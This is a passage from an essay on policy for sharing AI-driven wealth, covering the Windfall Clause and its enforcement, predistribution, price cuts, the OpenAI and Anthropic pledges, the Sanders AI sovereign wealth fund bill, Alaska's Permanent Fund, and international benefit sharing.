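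The winner's level of safety is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and each loser gets $1-e$, where $e$ measures how much companies mind losing to a rival. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds its closest rival's by $\Delta$, and everyone knows this. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$. Winning this way is worth about $s-\Delta$ to the rival, while losing is worth $(1-e)s$. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than

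$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or 1, if the lead is greater than $e$. With a lead of 0.3 and $e = 0.5$, its safety is 60%, which means a 40% chance of disaster.

Now suppose that the winner has to give part of the prize to good causes, and that every company values a donated dollar at 60 cents. The losers value the donations as much as the winner does, so they mind losing less and have less reason to cut corners on safety. In this example, a pledge of 53% of the prize is enough to make the leader completely safe, and it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.79.

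Companies can also gain by joining a pledge before they know who will lead. In the main example in Bova and colleagues, with two companies, the average risk of disaster is 23% and each company has an expected payoff of 0.58. If both pledge the whole prize, neither has any reason to cut corners, and the risk disappears. Both are then better off if they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. With five companies, the risk is 45%, and by the same formula the threshold falls to 33 cents. Companies therefore stand to gain more from a strong pledge when the race is more dangerous.

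However, the brackets in the Windfall Clause report are much too weak to have this effect. A company that earned 2% of gross world product would still keep 90% of its profit. In the two-company example, if both companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents, a 10% pledge lowers the average risk only from about 23% to 21.5%. The model is an argument for giving away most of the prize, which no company has offered to do.

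The agreement would also take effect only once every competitor had signed, so any one company could block it by refusing. Bova and colleagues model only companies and assume that exactly one of them wins, which leaves out government projects and races with several winners. A company so far ahead that it could be completely safe and still win would lose money by joining.

They describe the clause as highly credible, because companies would rarely want to leave it after learning who is ahead. That reasoning applies only to companies still in the race. The model assumes that the winner pays, but a company that has won has already benefited from its rivals' restraint and may have much less reason to pay.

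### What happens if the winner doesn't pay

O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to some simple ways a company might avoid paying. It could not legally hand its profits to shareholders first, because it would have to set aside what it owed. It also could not avoid paying by selling the AI system at full value to a company that hadn't signed, because the proceeds would count as profit.

A sale before the system had proved its value would be harder to deal with. Suppose a company sold an unfinished system for $500 billion. Even if all of that were profit, the company would owe less than $4 billion. If the buyer hadn't signed the clause and went on to earn $2.4 trillion a year, the world would lose $251 billion a year. The contract could forbid such a sale, but the body due to receive the money would then have to persuade a court to enforce the ban.

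Such a promise could be hard to enforce under English law. When a company breaks a contract, the usual remedy is compensation for losses that both sides could have foreseen as reasonably likely. Courts also compensate for a lost chance, unless the chance was merely speculative. A judge might well consider it speculative that any company would earn 1% of the world's output until one had done so. To prove otherwise, a charity suing the company would need technical records that the company had good reason to keep secret.

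A judge can also order a company to carry out its promise, but normally won't if this would force the company to break a contract with someone who bought the system in good faith. Selling the system in breach of the promise could therefore rule out the best remedy. English courts also won't make such an order if the charity gave nothing in return for the promise. American courts have traditionally been more willing to enforce promises to charities, so a company's choice of legal system would matter a great deal.

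When the penalties are weak, a company may do better by breaking its promise. Keeping it means paying $251 billion for certain, while a company that breaks it may lose in court and pay a similar amount plus legal fees, or may pay much less or nothing. Lawyers could reduce this temptation by writing a contract that sends disputes about damages to a panel of AI experts. The company could also promise shares instead of cash, because English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. Neither solution is certain to work, and a company would probably insist that the panel include some experts who doubted that AI would become so profitable.

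A company this rich might also be able to ignore the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. Among other safeguards, they suggest giving the charity access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit, but the company would have to keep that promise too.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, by Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, criticises the clause and also suggests that no company may ever earn enough for it to apply. The American telephone monopoly Bell had revenue of about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the US government later broke it up. Britain eventually nationalised the East India Company, even though it had its own armies. A government strong enough to break up or nationalise an AI company could also tax it, so the clause might not be needed. The clause matters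 most if a company becomes too profitable for existing taxes to deal with but remains weak enough for a court to control, and that situation may not last long.

### Spreading the gains earlier

Huang and Manning mainly object that the clause starts to help only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. They would prefer predistribution, which gives people assets, skills and access to AI beforehand. Their essay for the Collective Intelligence Project understates the clause's effect by saying that a company earning 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of its profits. The correct figure is 18% of profits, which is 1.81% of world output. Their objection doesn't depend on this mistake, since a company that donated 18% would still keep over $9 trillion a year.

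The political part of their argument is stronger. If governments no longer needed citizens' work and taxes, citizens could do little to stop them from cutting payments. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, argue that by the time voters saw the need for large-scale redistribution, the rich might already be able to prevent it. A basic income could count as predistribution if it started early enough for people to buy tools and learn skills, but Huang and Manning fear governments would wait until the labour market had collapsed.

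Huang and Manning give the American GI Bill of 1944 as an example of what they want. It paid for veterans' education and helped them get loans for homes and businesses, and many of their families still benefit. For AI, they suggest paying for electricity and internet access in poor regions, giving everyone a basic allowance of computing power, and offering prizes for AI tools that improve health or education.

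Some of these measures would lose much of their value if machines did all the work. The GI Bill helped veterans get jobs that employers needed people to do. If employers no longer needed people, training a Bangladeshi textile worker to use AI would not secure her an income for long. Huang and Manning reply that people could still own AI assets and have AI systems work for them. That is a good argument for giving people assets but a weaker one for training them, except while machines do most of the work and people still do some.

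Predistribution also costs money now, and most AI companies have yet to make large profits. A windfall clause is cheap for companies because they may never have to pay. Governments could do both, and Huang and Manning accept that some redistribution may be necessary. But a company that signed a windfall clause could use it to argue against giving up anything sooner.

### Cutting prices instead of donating profits

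A company can also share the gains by charging less. In *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, Schnidman and Korinek find that a company can do more for social welfare by charging lower prices than by extracting large profits to give away.

Suppose an AI tutor costs almost nothing to run, and the most that each of 100 million families would pay for it is spread evenly from nothing to $20 a month. The most profitable price is $10, at which half of the families buy it and the company earns $500 million a month. If the company gives away all of that profit, the other 50 million families still have no tutor. Offering the tutor for free would let every family use it and raise the total benefit from $750 million to $1 billion a month. The $10 price therefore loses a quarter of the possible benefit, and donating the profit doesn't recover that loss.

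An AI company has to pay for research and chips, so it can't give everything away. Schnidman and Korinek therefore also recommend charging less to people in special need, such as those in poor countries. Drug companies already do this with some medicines. Huang and Manning make the same suggestion for AI. It would be especially easy to sell AI this way if the company could stop customers in rich countries from using cheap foreign accounts.

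Lower prices would help customers as soon as a service went on sale, rather than only after a company earned 1% of world output. But they would not help people without electricity or a phone, and a company could raise its prices again at any time. Schnidman and Korinek also find that using transformative AI for research and investment before consumption can increase growth and welfare. This would make later generations richer, but people who died in the meantime would miss out, as they would under a low tax on capital.

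### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI once had a rule that resembled a windfall clause. In 2019, when it was still a nonprofit, it created a company whose first investors could earn no more than 100 times their investment. The nonprofit would get anything above that. The limit applied to each investor's return rather than the company's yearly profit, so it could have taken effect long before OpenAI earned 1% of world output.

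In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this system with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. It would get more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. It planned to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

The table compares the two systems in a simplified case where all of the company's value would otherwise go to investors under the original limit. It leaves out later investors, who had lower limits, and the foundation's right to extra shares.

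| Growth in the value of the first investment | Nonprofit's share under the profit cap | Nonprofit's share under the 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 0% | 26% |
| 135 times | 26% | 26% |
| 200 times | 50% | 26% |
| 1,000 times | 90% | 26% |

The nonprofit therefore stands to gain if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but it gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became the kind of company the cap was meant for. The change shows that a company can renegotiate a promise as large profits get closer. OpenAI couldn't simply drop the old terms, because it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities. A promise to the world's poor would need someone with similar power to defend it.

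The great advantage of the foundation's shares over the Windfall Clause is that they are already worth something. But $130 billion would be a single payment of only about $16 for each person in the world, and the foundation's directors decide who benefits. If they sell shares to pay for medical research today, the foundation will have a smaller stake in any later windfall.

In January 2026 Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and all seven Anthropic founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Forbes had estimated their wealth at about $3.7 billion each, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. The Forbes estimate was already out of date because Anthropic was discussing an investment that would nearly double its value to $350 billion.

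If the founders' wealth is nearly all in Anthropic shares, the pledge covers roughly a tenth of the company. The other shareholders have not made this promise, and the founders choose which causes to fund and when. Many billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to donate more than half of their wealth, but it isn't legally binding. The Founders Pledge commits entrepreneurs by contract to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares. A similar contract would make the Anthropic founders' promise much harder to abandon.

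Anthropic also gives money as a company. According to Fortune (2026), its Claude Corps programme pays members to work with at least 400 organisations and gives each organisation $10,000 and free use of Claude. The grants total at least $4 million, which is useful to the organisations but tiny compared with the founders' pledge.

In all these cases, the company or its founders choose how much to give, and the people who depend on the money have no vote. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Altman had discussed a different arrangement with Senator Bernie Sanders, in which AI companies' shares would go into a public wealth fund.

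## Public ownership of AI companies

If the public owned part of the AI companies, its share of their profits would not depend on the generosity of founders or foundation directors. The largest proposed transfer of ownership to the public is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced in June 2026. It would give the federal government half of every large US AI company and put the shares into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments whose returns pay for dividends or public spending.

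### What the Sanders bill would do

The bill covers companies that make more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robots or large AI models. They would pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, so an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The company would keep all its cash and machines. The government would get half of each class of shares, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes.

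Companies that also do other business, such as Google, would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days of the bill becoming law. That deadline is hardly realistic, since the telephone company AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

A commission of seven people would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allow. Half of the votes can block any decision that needs a majority, and will usually win, because the other shareholders rarely all vote the same way. The directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Unlike a tax or windfall clause, this arrangement would give the public a say in how a company is run. The directors could, for example, press a company to follow Patel's release rule when its managers opposed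 it.

The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. That protection might not hold up in court, since the Supreme Court struck down similar protections for the heads of two agencies in 2020 and 2021.

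### From $7 trillion to $1,000 a year

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% yearly dividend could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people. (Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) has the wrong period in its headline. Monthly payments of that size would cost $4.1 trillion a year and use up the fund in under two years.)

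A $7 trillion fund made up of 50% stakes implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), so half of it would supply only 6% of the fund. Much of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and the owners of data centres.

Finding the cash is the harder problem. The bill says payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from the companies' dividends. To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders $700 billion a year. Large American companies typically pay a little over 1% of their share price in dividends, and OpenAI is still losing money. The last column of the table assumes that the companies pay 1%.

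| AI share prices | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person at 5% | Yearly payment from company dividends of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | $3.5 trillion | $510 | $100 |
| Stay the same | $7 trillion | $1,020 | $200 |
| Rise tenfold | $70 trillion | $10,200 | $2,050 |

Even the full $1,020 is less than 2% of a $60,000 salary, so it would supplement the income of someone who lost a job to AI but not replace their salary. If prices rose tenfold, a family of four would get about $41,000 a year, above the official American poverty line. A person living alone would still be well below the line for one person.

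The commission could sell shares to make up the difference. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, the fund would keep its value as long as share prices rose by at least about 5% a year. But the public's stake in the companies would fall from a half to about a quarter in 14 years, and its voting power would shrink too.

Sanders's office also argues that if AI shares fall, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would have no investment to lose. But the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, which would hurt people who had come to rely on its payments.

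The payments could still start early enough for an 80-year-old to collect several, while payments from a windfall clause might come decades from now or never.

### The cost of raising money

The bill would also tax every later issue of shares, although Sanders describes the transfer as a one-time tax. Whenever a company gave new shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the government an equal number for free. The government would therefore always own half, and only the other existing owners' percentage stakes would shrink when new investors came in.

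Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, wants to sell new shares to pay for a $10 billion data centre that would add $15 billion to the company's value. The company would then be worth $115 billion. The fund would still own half, or $57.5 billion, and the new investors would own $10 billion. The private owners' stake would fall from $50 billion to $47.5 billion, so they would vote against the project even though it is worth $5 billion more than it costs.

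In general, if a company raises $I$ by selling shares and its value rises by $G$, the earlier private owners gain only if

$$\frac{G}{2} > I$$

so each dollar raised has to create at least two dollars of value. Companies could avoid this by borrowing or by reinvesting their profits, but young AI companies have few profits and rely heavily on selling shares. They also pay their researchers partly in shares, which would become much more expensive for the owners.

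The threshold creates another odd incentive. A company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its equity, so many start-ups would try hard to stay small or find a buyer abroad.

Critics have mostly made broader objections. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the bill would deter innovation and give China the lead in AI, and the American Action Forum expects government directors to slow the arrival of new products. Both groups favour free markets and would probably object to any large public stake. But the rule on new shares gives them a valid objection, which Congress could largely address by exempting shares that a company sells for cash, letting the public's stake shrink as companies grew.

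Sanders might see slower investment as partly a benefit. He wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and the bill would slow it even if the commission never voted to do so.

### Smaller stakes

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. But some people who agree with Sanders on little else also support the idea of a public stake. On 5 June President Trump told reporters that he liked a plan that "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He gave no size or date and promised only to look into it. People in the industry had been discussing stakes of 1% to 5%.

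In April, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" for every citizen. By July, the company was discussing a specific offer in which it would give a 5% stake in itself and other AI companies would give a similar share. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the talks were very preliminary and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

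If OpenAI is worth $850 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.5 billion, or a single payment of about $124 to each American. If the government kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. Even if every company covered by the Sanders bill gave up 5%, the yearly payment would be only about $100. A 5% stake would raise as much money as a 50% stake only if taking the larger stake destroyed 90% of the companies' value.

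In 2021 Altman proposed a much bigger transfer, an American Equity Fund to which companies above a certain size would give shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*). Every adult would receive cash and shares. At that rate, the fund would receive more than OpenAI's present offer within three years, and half of the original owners' stake within about 28 years.

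If it applied only to the companies Sanders has in mind, Altman's plan would also raise $350 billion a year (2.5% of $14 trillion). The companies would not need to pay dividends, because people could sell the shares they received. The plan works much like the yearly harvest from capital in Korinek and Lockwood's model, with the public paid in shares.

Anthropic has supported a national fund with stakes in AI and, more recently, "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. The priority would direct money to those most likely to need it, though officials would have to predict whose jobs were in danger.

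| Proposal | Public stake | Who would benefit | When | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% | People in the United States | Shares 90 days after the bill becomes law, payments once Congress votes for them | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Trump's "partnership" | Not stated | The American public | Not stated | Under consideration in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's offer | 5%, if other companies join | American households | Not stated | Early talks in July 2026 |
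| American Equity Fund | 2.5% more each year | Adult Americans | Every year | Proposed in Altman's 2021 essay |
| Anthropic's accounts | Not stated | Everyone, with priority for exposed workers | Not stated | Proposed in a company paper |

How people receive the shares could matter as much as the size of the stake. OpenAI's offer leaves open the possibility of putting shares into Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for children. A 50-year-old who lost her job to AI would then get nothing, and a baby born in 2026 generally couldn't withdraw the money until turning 18 in 2044.

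Some observers doubt that AI companies' main purpose is to share wealth. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A government that owned shares might well be slower to let a company fail. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund to rescue AI companies, and any smaller deal should include the same rule.

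### What Americans think

The polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June whether AI companies should have to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. Support was 69%, falling to 64% when the question linked the proposal to Sanders (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). Among Republicans, 48% supported it even when it was linked to Sanders, and support was highest among people aged 18 to 29, at 81% (Verasight, 2026). The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.8 percentage points.

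This is strong support for such a radical measure. But Verasight began polling on the day Sanders introduced the bill, so few people could have heard the arguments against it. Opponents would spend heavily on advertising before any vote. In the same poll, only 30% trusted the government more than the leading AI developers to judge whether a model is safe. Many people apparently want the public to get some of the money but don't have much faith in the officials who would vote the shares.

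### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho compare the main ways to support everyone after machines have replaced most workers, setting aside how the state raises the money. A universal basic income gives people control only over what they buy. They can still vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies, but they have no direct claim on the companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also exercises a shareholder's powers on their behalf. With universal basic capital, people own the shares and vote them directly.

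The order isn't strict. If a 50% stake were divided equally among Americans, each would hold about 0.00000015% of the votes, too few to influence a company alone. A fund that votes all the shares together can change what a company does, so it might give citizens more control if they have some control over the fund. If the government stopped listening to them, they would be better off holding their own shares.

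Control matters because workers have long had power apart from their votes. Dockworkers who want better treatment can shut down a port by going on strike. Trammell and Ho suggest that this kind of pressure, made easier by cities and widespread literacy, may help explain why democracy and the welfare state grew after the industrial revolution. If robots load the ships, people who live on a basic income have no labor to withhold, and a government could cut their payments without losing any output.

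To show what a full replacement for strikes might look like, Trammell and Ho imagine giving people machines with kill switches, so that owners could shut down part of the economy in protest. They acknowledge that the risks would be immense. An attacker who gained control of millions of kill switches could cause a disaster. The example still shows how much weaker an ordinary share is than a strike, because managers may ignore a small shareholder and a court may not help her.

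Trammell and Ho also give a good reason for optimism. Every developed country already makes large payments to people whose work it doesn't need, especially the elderly. Rich people who evade taxes face a legal system funded by other people's taxes, and this arrangement could last after most people stop working.

Pensions are only partial evidence that the owners of a fully automated economy would support people who do not work. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to need one. The owners would have no reason to expect that they would one day live on a basic income. Support for people who have been disabled from birth is better evidence, because most taxpayers know they will never be in that position. But it costs much less than supporting nearly everyone would.

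Even if control matters, the government could give people cash and let them buy shares. Trammell and Ho offer three possible reasons not to. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership could protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, a benefit that individual buyers would ignore. A large fund can also invest in private companies that small savers can't buy into.

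People who receive shares can also sell them too cheaply. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs for very little to buyers who built large fortunes. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would stop a sick person from using her shares to pay for treatment. Letting people spend the dividends but not sell the shares, at least for some years, seems a reasonable compromise.

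### A share of computing power

Altman suggested another form of ownership, "universal basic compute", on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. Instead of a basic income, everyone might get a share of the computing power that runs a future AI model. They could use it, sell it or donate it to cancer research.

The slice could be worth more than its price to someone who has a use for it. A teacher could run a tutor for her whole class, and a patients' group could pool its members' shares to search for a drug that no company wants to develop. At GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price, $1,000 would buy about 33 million output tokens, which is a lot for one person's questions but not much for a team of agents.

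Most people would probably sell much of their slice, and a few large companies would be the main buyers. The plan would then be close to a basic income, except that its value would change with the price of computing. If everyone received a fixed amount of computing power worth $1,000 today, and the price halved every year, that amount would be worth about $31 after five years. A fixed percentage of all computing power would hold its value much better, because the total keeps growing.

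Basic compute might also give people leverage over AI companies, which would notice at once if the public owned a tenth of all computing power and refused to sell it. But the machines would still be in the companies' data centres, and an operator could go on using them anyway. For the threat to work, the public would need its own data centres or a court willing to intervene. Owning computing power would also not give anyone access to a restricted model, because the operator could decide which requests the model refuses.

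### Alaska's Permanent Fund

The closest working precedent is in Alaska, where the state owns most of the land from which companies pump oil. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 so that at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from minerals goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests the money around the world, and since 1982 it has paid a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year, including children. It holds over $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

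The findings in the Sanders bill list payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure includes a one-off payment to help with energy costs. Even without that payment, the dividend fell by more than 60% in three years, so a family could not safely budget around it.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had looked similar before Alaska's dividend began in 1982. In their 2018 study, the dividend had no clear effect on the share of people with jobs, but it raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less, but that spending from the dividend created jobs for others. That spending would no longer create jobs if machines did the work.

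The economist Matthew Berman found that Alaska's dividend had substantially reduced poverty among Alaska Natives in rural areas. Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer found that police recorded 10% more incidents involving alcohol or drugs in the four weeks after each payment, but 8% fewer property crimes. Smaller, more frequent payments might reduce the rise in alcohol and drug incidents. None of these studies can show what happens when people live entirely on dividends, because almost no Alaskan does.

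Alaska's dividend has been much easier to cut than the fund that pays it. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve the dividend annually, like other spending. Since 2018, a law has let the state spend about 5% of the fund's average value each year on both government and the dividend. In 2025, less than a fifth of that money went to the dividend.

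The Sanders bill has the same weakness, because it only authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund each year, and Congress would have to vote for the money every time. Congress could also spend all of that money on health care, education or housing. Those may be good uses, but a displaced worker who expected $1,020 in cash might get none. Alaska's constitution at least prevents the state from spending its fund's capital. The Sanders bill would be an ordinary federal law, so a later Congress could repeal it and sell the shares.

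### How AI shares differ from oil

Alaska could charge for its oil without taking anything from anyone because it already owned the oil, but the government doesn't own AI companies. Sanders argues that AI is still a public resource, because companies trained their models on books, art, computer code and conversations that hundreds of millions of people produced. This argument supports some public claim on the profits, but it doesn't show that the claim should be 50%, or that chipmakers owe as much as the companies that used the data.

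Oil also can't move, whereas an AI company could try to reincorporate abroad. The bill would still treat the company as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. This would prevent a company from avoiding the bill by moving only on paper, but researchers could still leave to start a new company in another country.

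The Permanent Fund spreads its money over thousands of investments, whereas the Sanders fund would hold only AI companies. This is risky, but it means that if AI replaces workers and makes its owners rich, the dividend will rise just as wages fall. If AI falls short of expectations, the dividend will be small, but most people will still have their jobs.

This insurance fails if AI replaces workers without making AI companies very profitable. Competition and free open-weight models could lower the price of AI so much that most of the gains go to the businesses that use it. A fund with shares across the whole economy would then protect workers better, but the same money would buy them a smaller stake in AI companies, so they would gain less if those companies did become very profitable.

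### Is it expropriation?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. Taxes don't normally count as taking property, and the bill calls the transfer an excise tax, but companies would have to pay it in newly issued shares rather than money. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop, as much as 47% in one season, without compensating them. AI companies would probably make a similar argument, but new shares differ from raisins in several ways, so it is hard to predict who would win.

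The owners would include people and organisations that few voters want to tax. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would shrink from about 26% to 13%. With OpenAI valued at $850 billion, the foundation would lose about $110 billion that it could have spent on its health and AI programmes. Retirement savers would also lose, but share ownership is so unequal that most people would gain overall. If the $7 trillion loss fell on households in proportion to their shareholdings, the poorer half would lose about $77 billion but have a claim on roughly half of the fund.

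The stronger objection is that investors who had once lost half of a successful company would expect it to happen again, in AI or in the next important industry, and would demand higher returns before investing. A government can avoid much of this by giving something in exchange for the shares. In August 2025 the Trump administration took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel under an existing law on chip subsidies. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios, though chip shares in general had also done well. The government could ask AI companies for shares in return for public land, electricity connections or research money. That would raise less than Sanders wants, but it would be easier to defend in court and less likely to frighten investors.

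### A state that profits from what it regulates

If the US government had owned half of Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, its restrictions on their models would have affected its own income. A safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 10% would cost the Sanders fund $700 billion and reduce each person's yearly payment by about $100. Voters might then oppose rules they would otherwise support. In Japan, the finance ministry owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, and health campaigners have long blamed that stake for the country's weak smoking laws.

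A stake in only one company could be worse, because the government could raise the value of its shares by restricting that company's rivals. This is a good reason to insist on equal stakes in all AI companies or none.

Governments already profit from companies they regulate. The 21% federal tax on corporate profits gives the government a financial interest similar to a 21% nonvoting stake. An additional 5% stake would not change its incentives much, but an additional 50% would. Sanders's bill tries to address this conflict of interest by giving the commission an explicit duty to protect public safety and separating it from the agencies that decide on releases. The bill also requires the commission to publish its votes every three months, which would also help. Even with these measures, people who want larger payments would still apply pressure, as they would if the shares went to individuals.

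### People outside the United States

All of these proposals leave out most of the world's people. OpenAI's wording covers every citizen, which could exclude immigrants who live and pay taxes in the United States. Sanders refers to every man, woman and child in the country, though Congress would decide who gets a payment.

This fits badly with his own argument. If AI companies owe the public a share because they built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, they also owe the Bangladeshi programmer whose code they used and the Nigerian novelist whose books they copied. Foreign customers would help pay the dividend, because half of any profit on a subscription sold in Lagos would belong to the American fund.

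The $350 billion would come to about $43 each if it were shared equally among the world's 8.2 billion people. If it went only to the roughly 800 million who live on less than $3 a day, each would get about $440, or 40% of a year's income at $3 a day. A prioritarian would find it very hard to justify giving the money to Americans instead. But American voters would have to approve the plan, and they are much more likely to approve a dividend for themselves.

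Other governments could buy shares in AI companies for their citizens, as Norway already does through its oil fund, but the countries with the least to invest would get the smallest stakes. A large country might demand shares as a condition of letting an AI company sell to its people. India could perhaps succeed, but Malawi has too few paying customers for the threat of losing access to matter.

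## Proposals for sharing AI benefits between countries

Most people live in countries that can neither tax the leading AI companies nor afford many of their shares. They are also less likely to use AI. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North (roughly, the rich countries) used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, according to Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026). The worldwide share was 17.8%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, 70.1%, and the United States ranked 21st with 31.3%.

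Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reported a gap in AI use between the Global North and South of 10.6 percentage points in the second half of 2025. The gap later widened to 12.1 points. But use in the South also rose by 1.3 points, and at that pace it would reach the North's present level in two to four years.

These figures count someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who runs agents all day, so they probably understate the difference in what people get from AI. They also don't show how low use is in the countries slowest to adopt AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* put use below 10% in some of the least developed countries, and estimated that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they need to use AI. Use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos than their income and internet access would predict,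 probably because AI models have little text to learn from in those countries' main languages.

Computing power is distributed between countries much more unequally than AI use. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity in the AI supercomputers Epoch could identify, and China had about 15%. A country with no data centres can still use AI over the internet, but only while the owners of data centres abroad allow it.

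### Chips, access or money

Benefit sharing is the deliberate transfer of AI resources, access to AI systems, or money derived from AI to countries that do not lead in AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes what each kind of transfer could look like.

Governments could jointly fund a pool of computing power, much as European states fund the particle physics laboratory CERN. A team in Malawi could then adapt an open-weight model to Chichewa, the country's main language. The team would also need data and skilled engineers. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there, so unless the pool also included money for salaries, most of the people who trained with it might emigrate.

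Donors could subsidise the use of AI models in poor countries, as they already do with vaccines. In early 2025, moderate use of an advanced model through its developer's programming interface cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Covering 90% of that cost for 100 million people would take about $19 billion a year, more than twice all international funding for HIV in 2025. The price of a given level of model ability falls quickly, so the same service should become much cheaper, but people would also want newer models.

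A subsidy for AI subscriptions would not reach people who are offline, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) therefore recommends "small AI", low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. A farmer without a smartphone could get better weather forecasts this way. These tools are probably the best value for money now, but a forecast will not replace the farmer's lost income if machines elsewhere produce her crop more cheaply.

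The third option is to share money through an international fund, which could buy shares in chipmakers, AI developers and other companies in the supply chain and pay out the dividends. Like the Sanders fund, it would have the most to give when AI companies were thriving. But someone would have to pay for the shares. A $100 billion fund that earned dividends of 1% would have $1 billion a year to distribute, or $1.25 for each of the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day. If the value of the shares and the dividends both rose tenfold, each person would get $12.50 a year.

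| What countries share | Example | Who pays | Who gains first | When | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Common computing pool | Governments | Local developers | After they build something useful | The pool's operator |
| Access | Subsidised AI models | Donors or AI companies | People with a phone and internet | Almost at once | The donor, the company or its government |
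| Money | Global fund that owns shares | Governments and companies | Anyone the fund chooses | Once the shares pay dividends | Contributors who stop paying, or officials who divert the money |

Money is the most flexible form of benefit sharing, because a village can spend it on mosquito nets if it needs those more than chatbots. But Dennis and colleagues point out that money does little for a country that wants to develop or regulate AI itself.

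### What the giver gets

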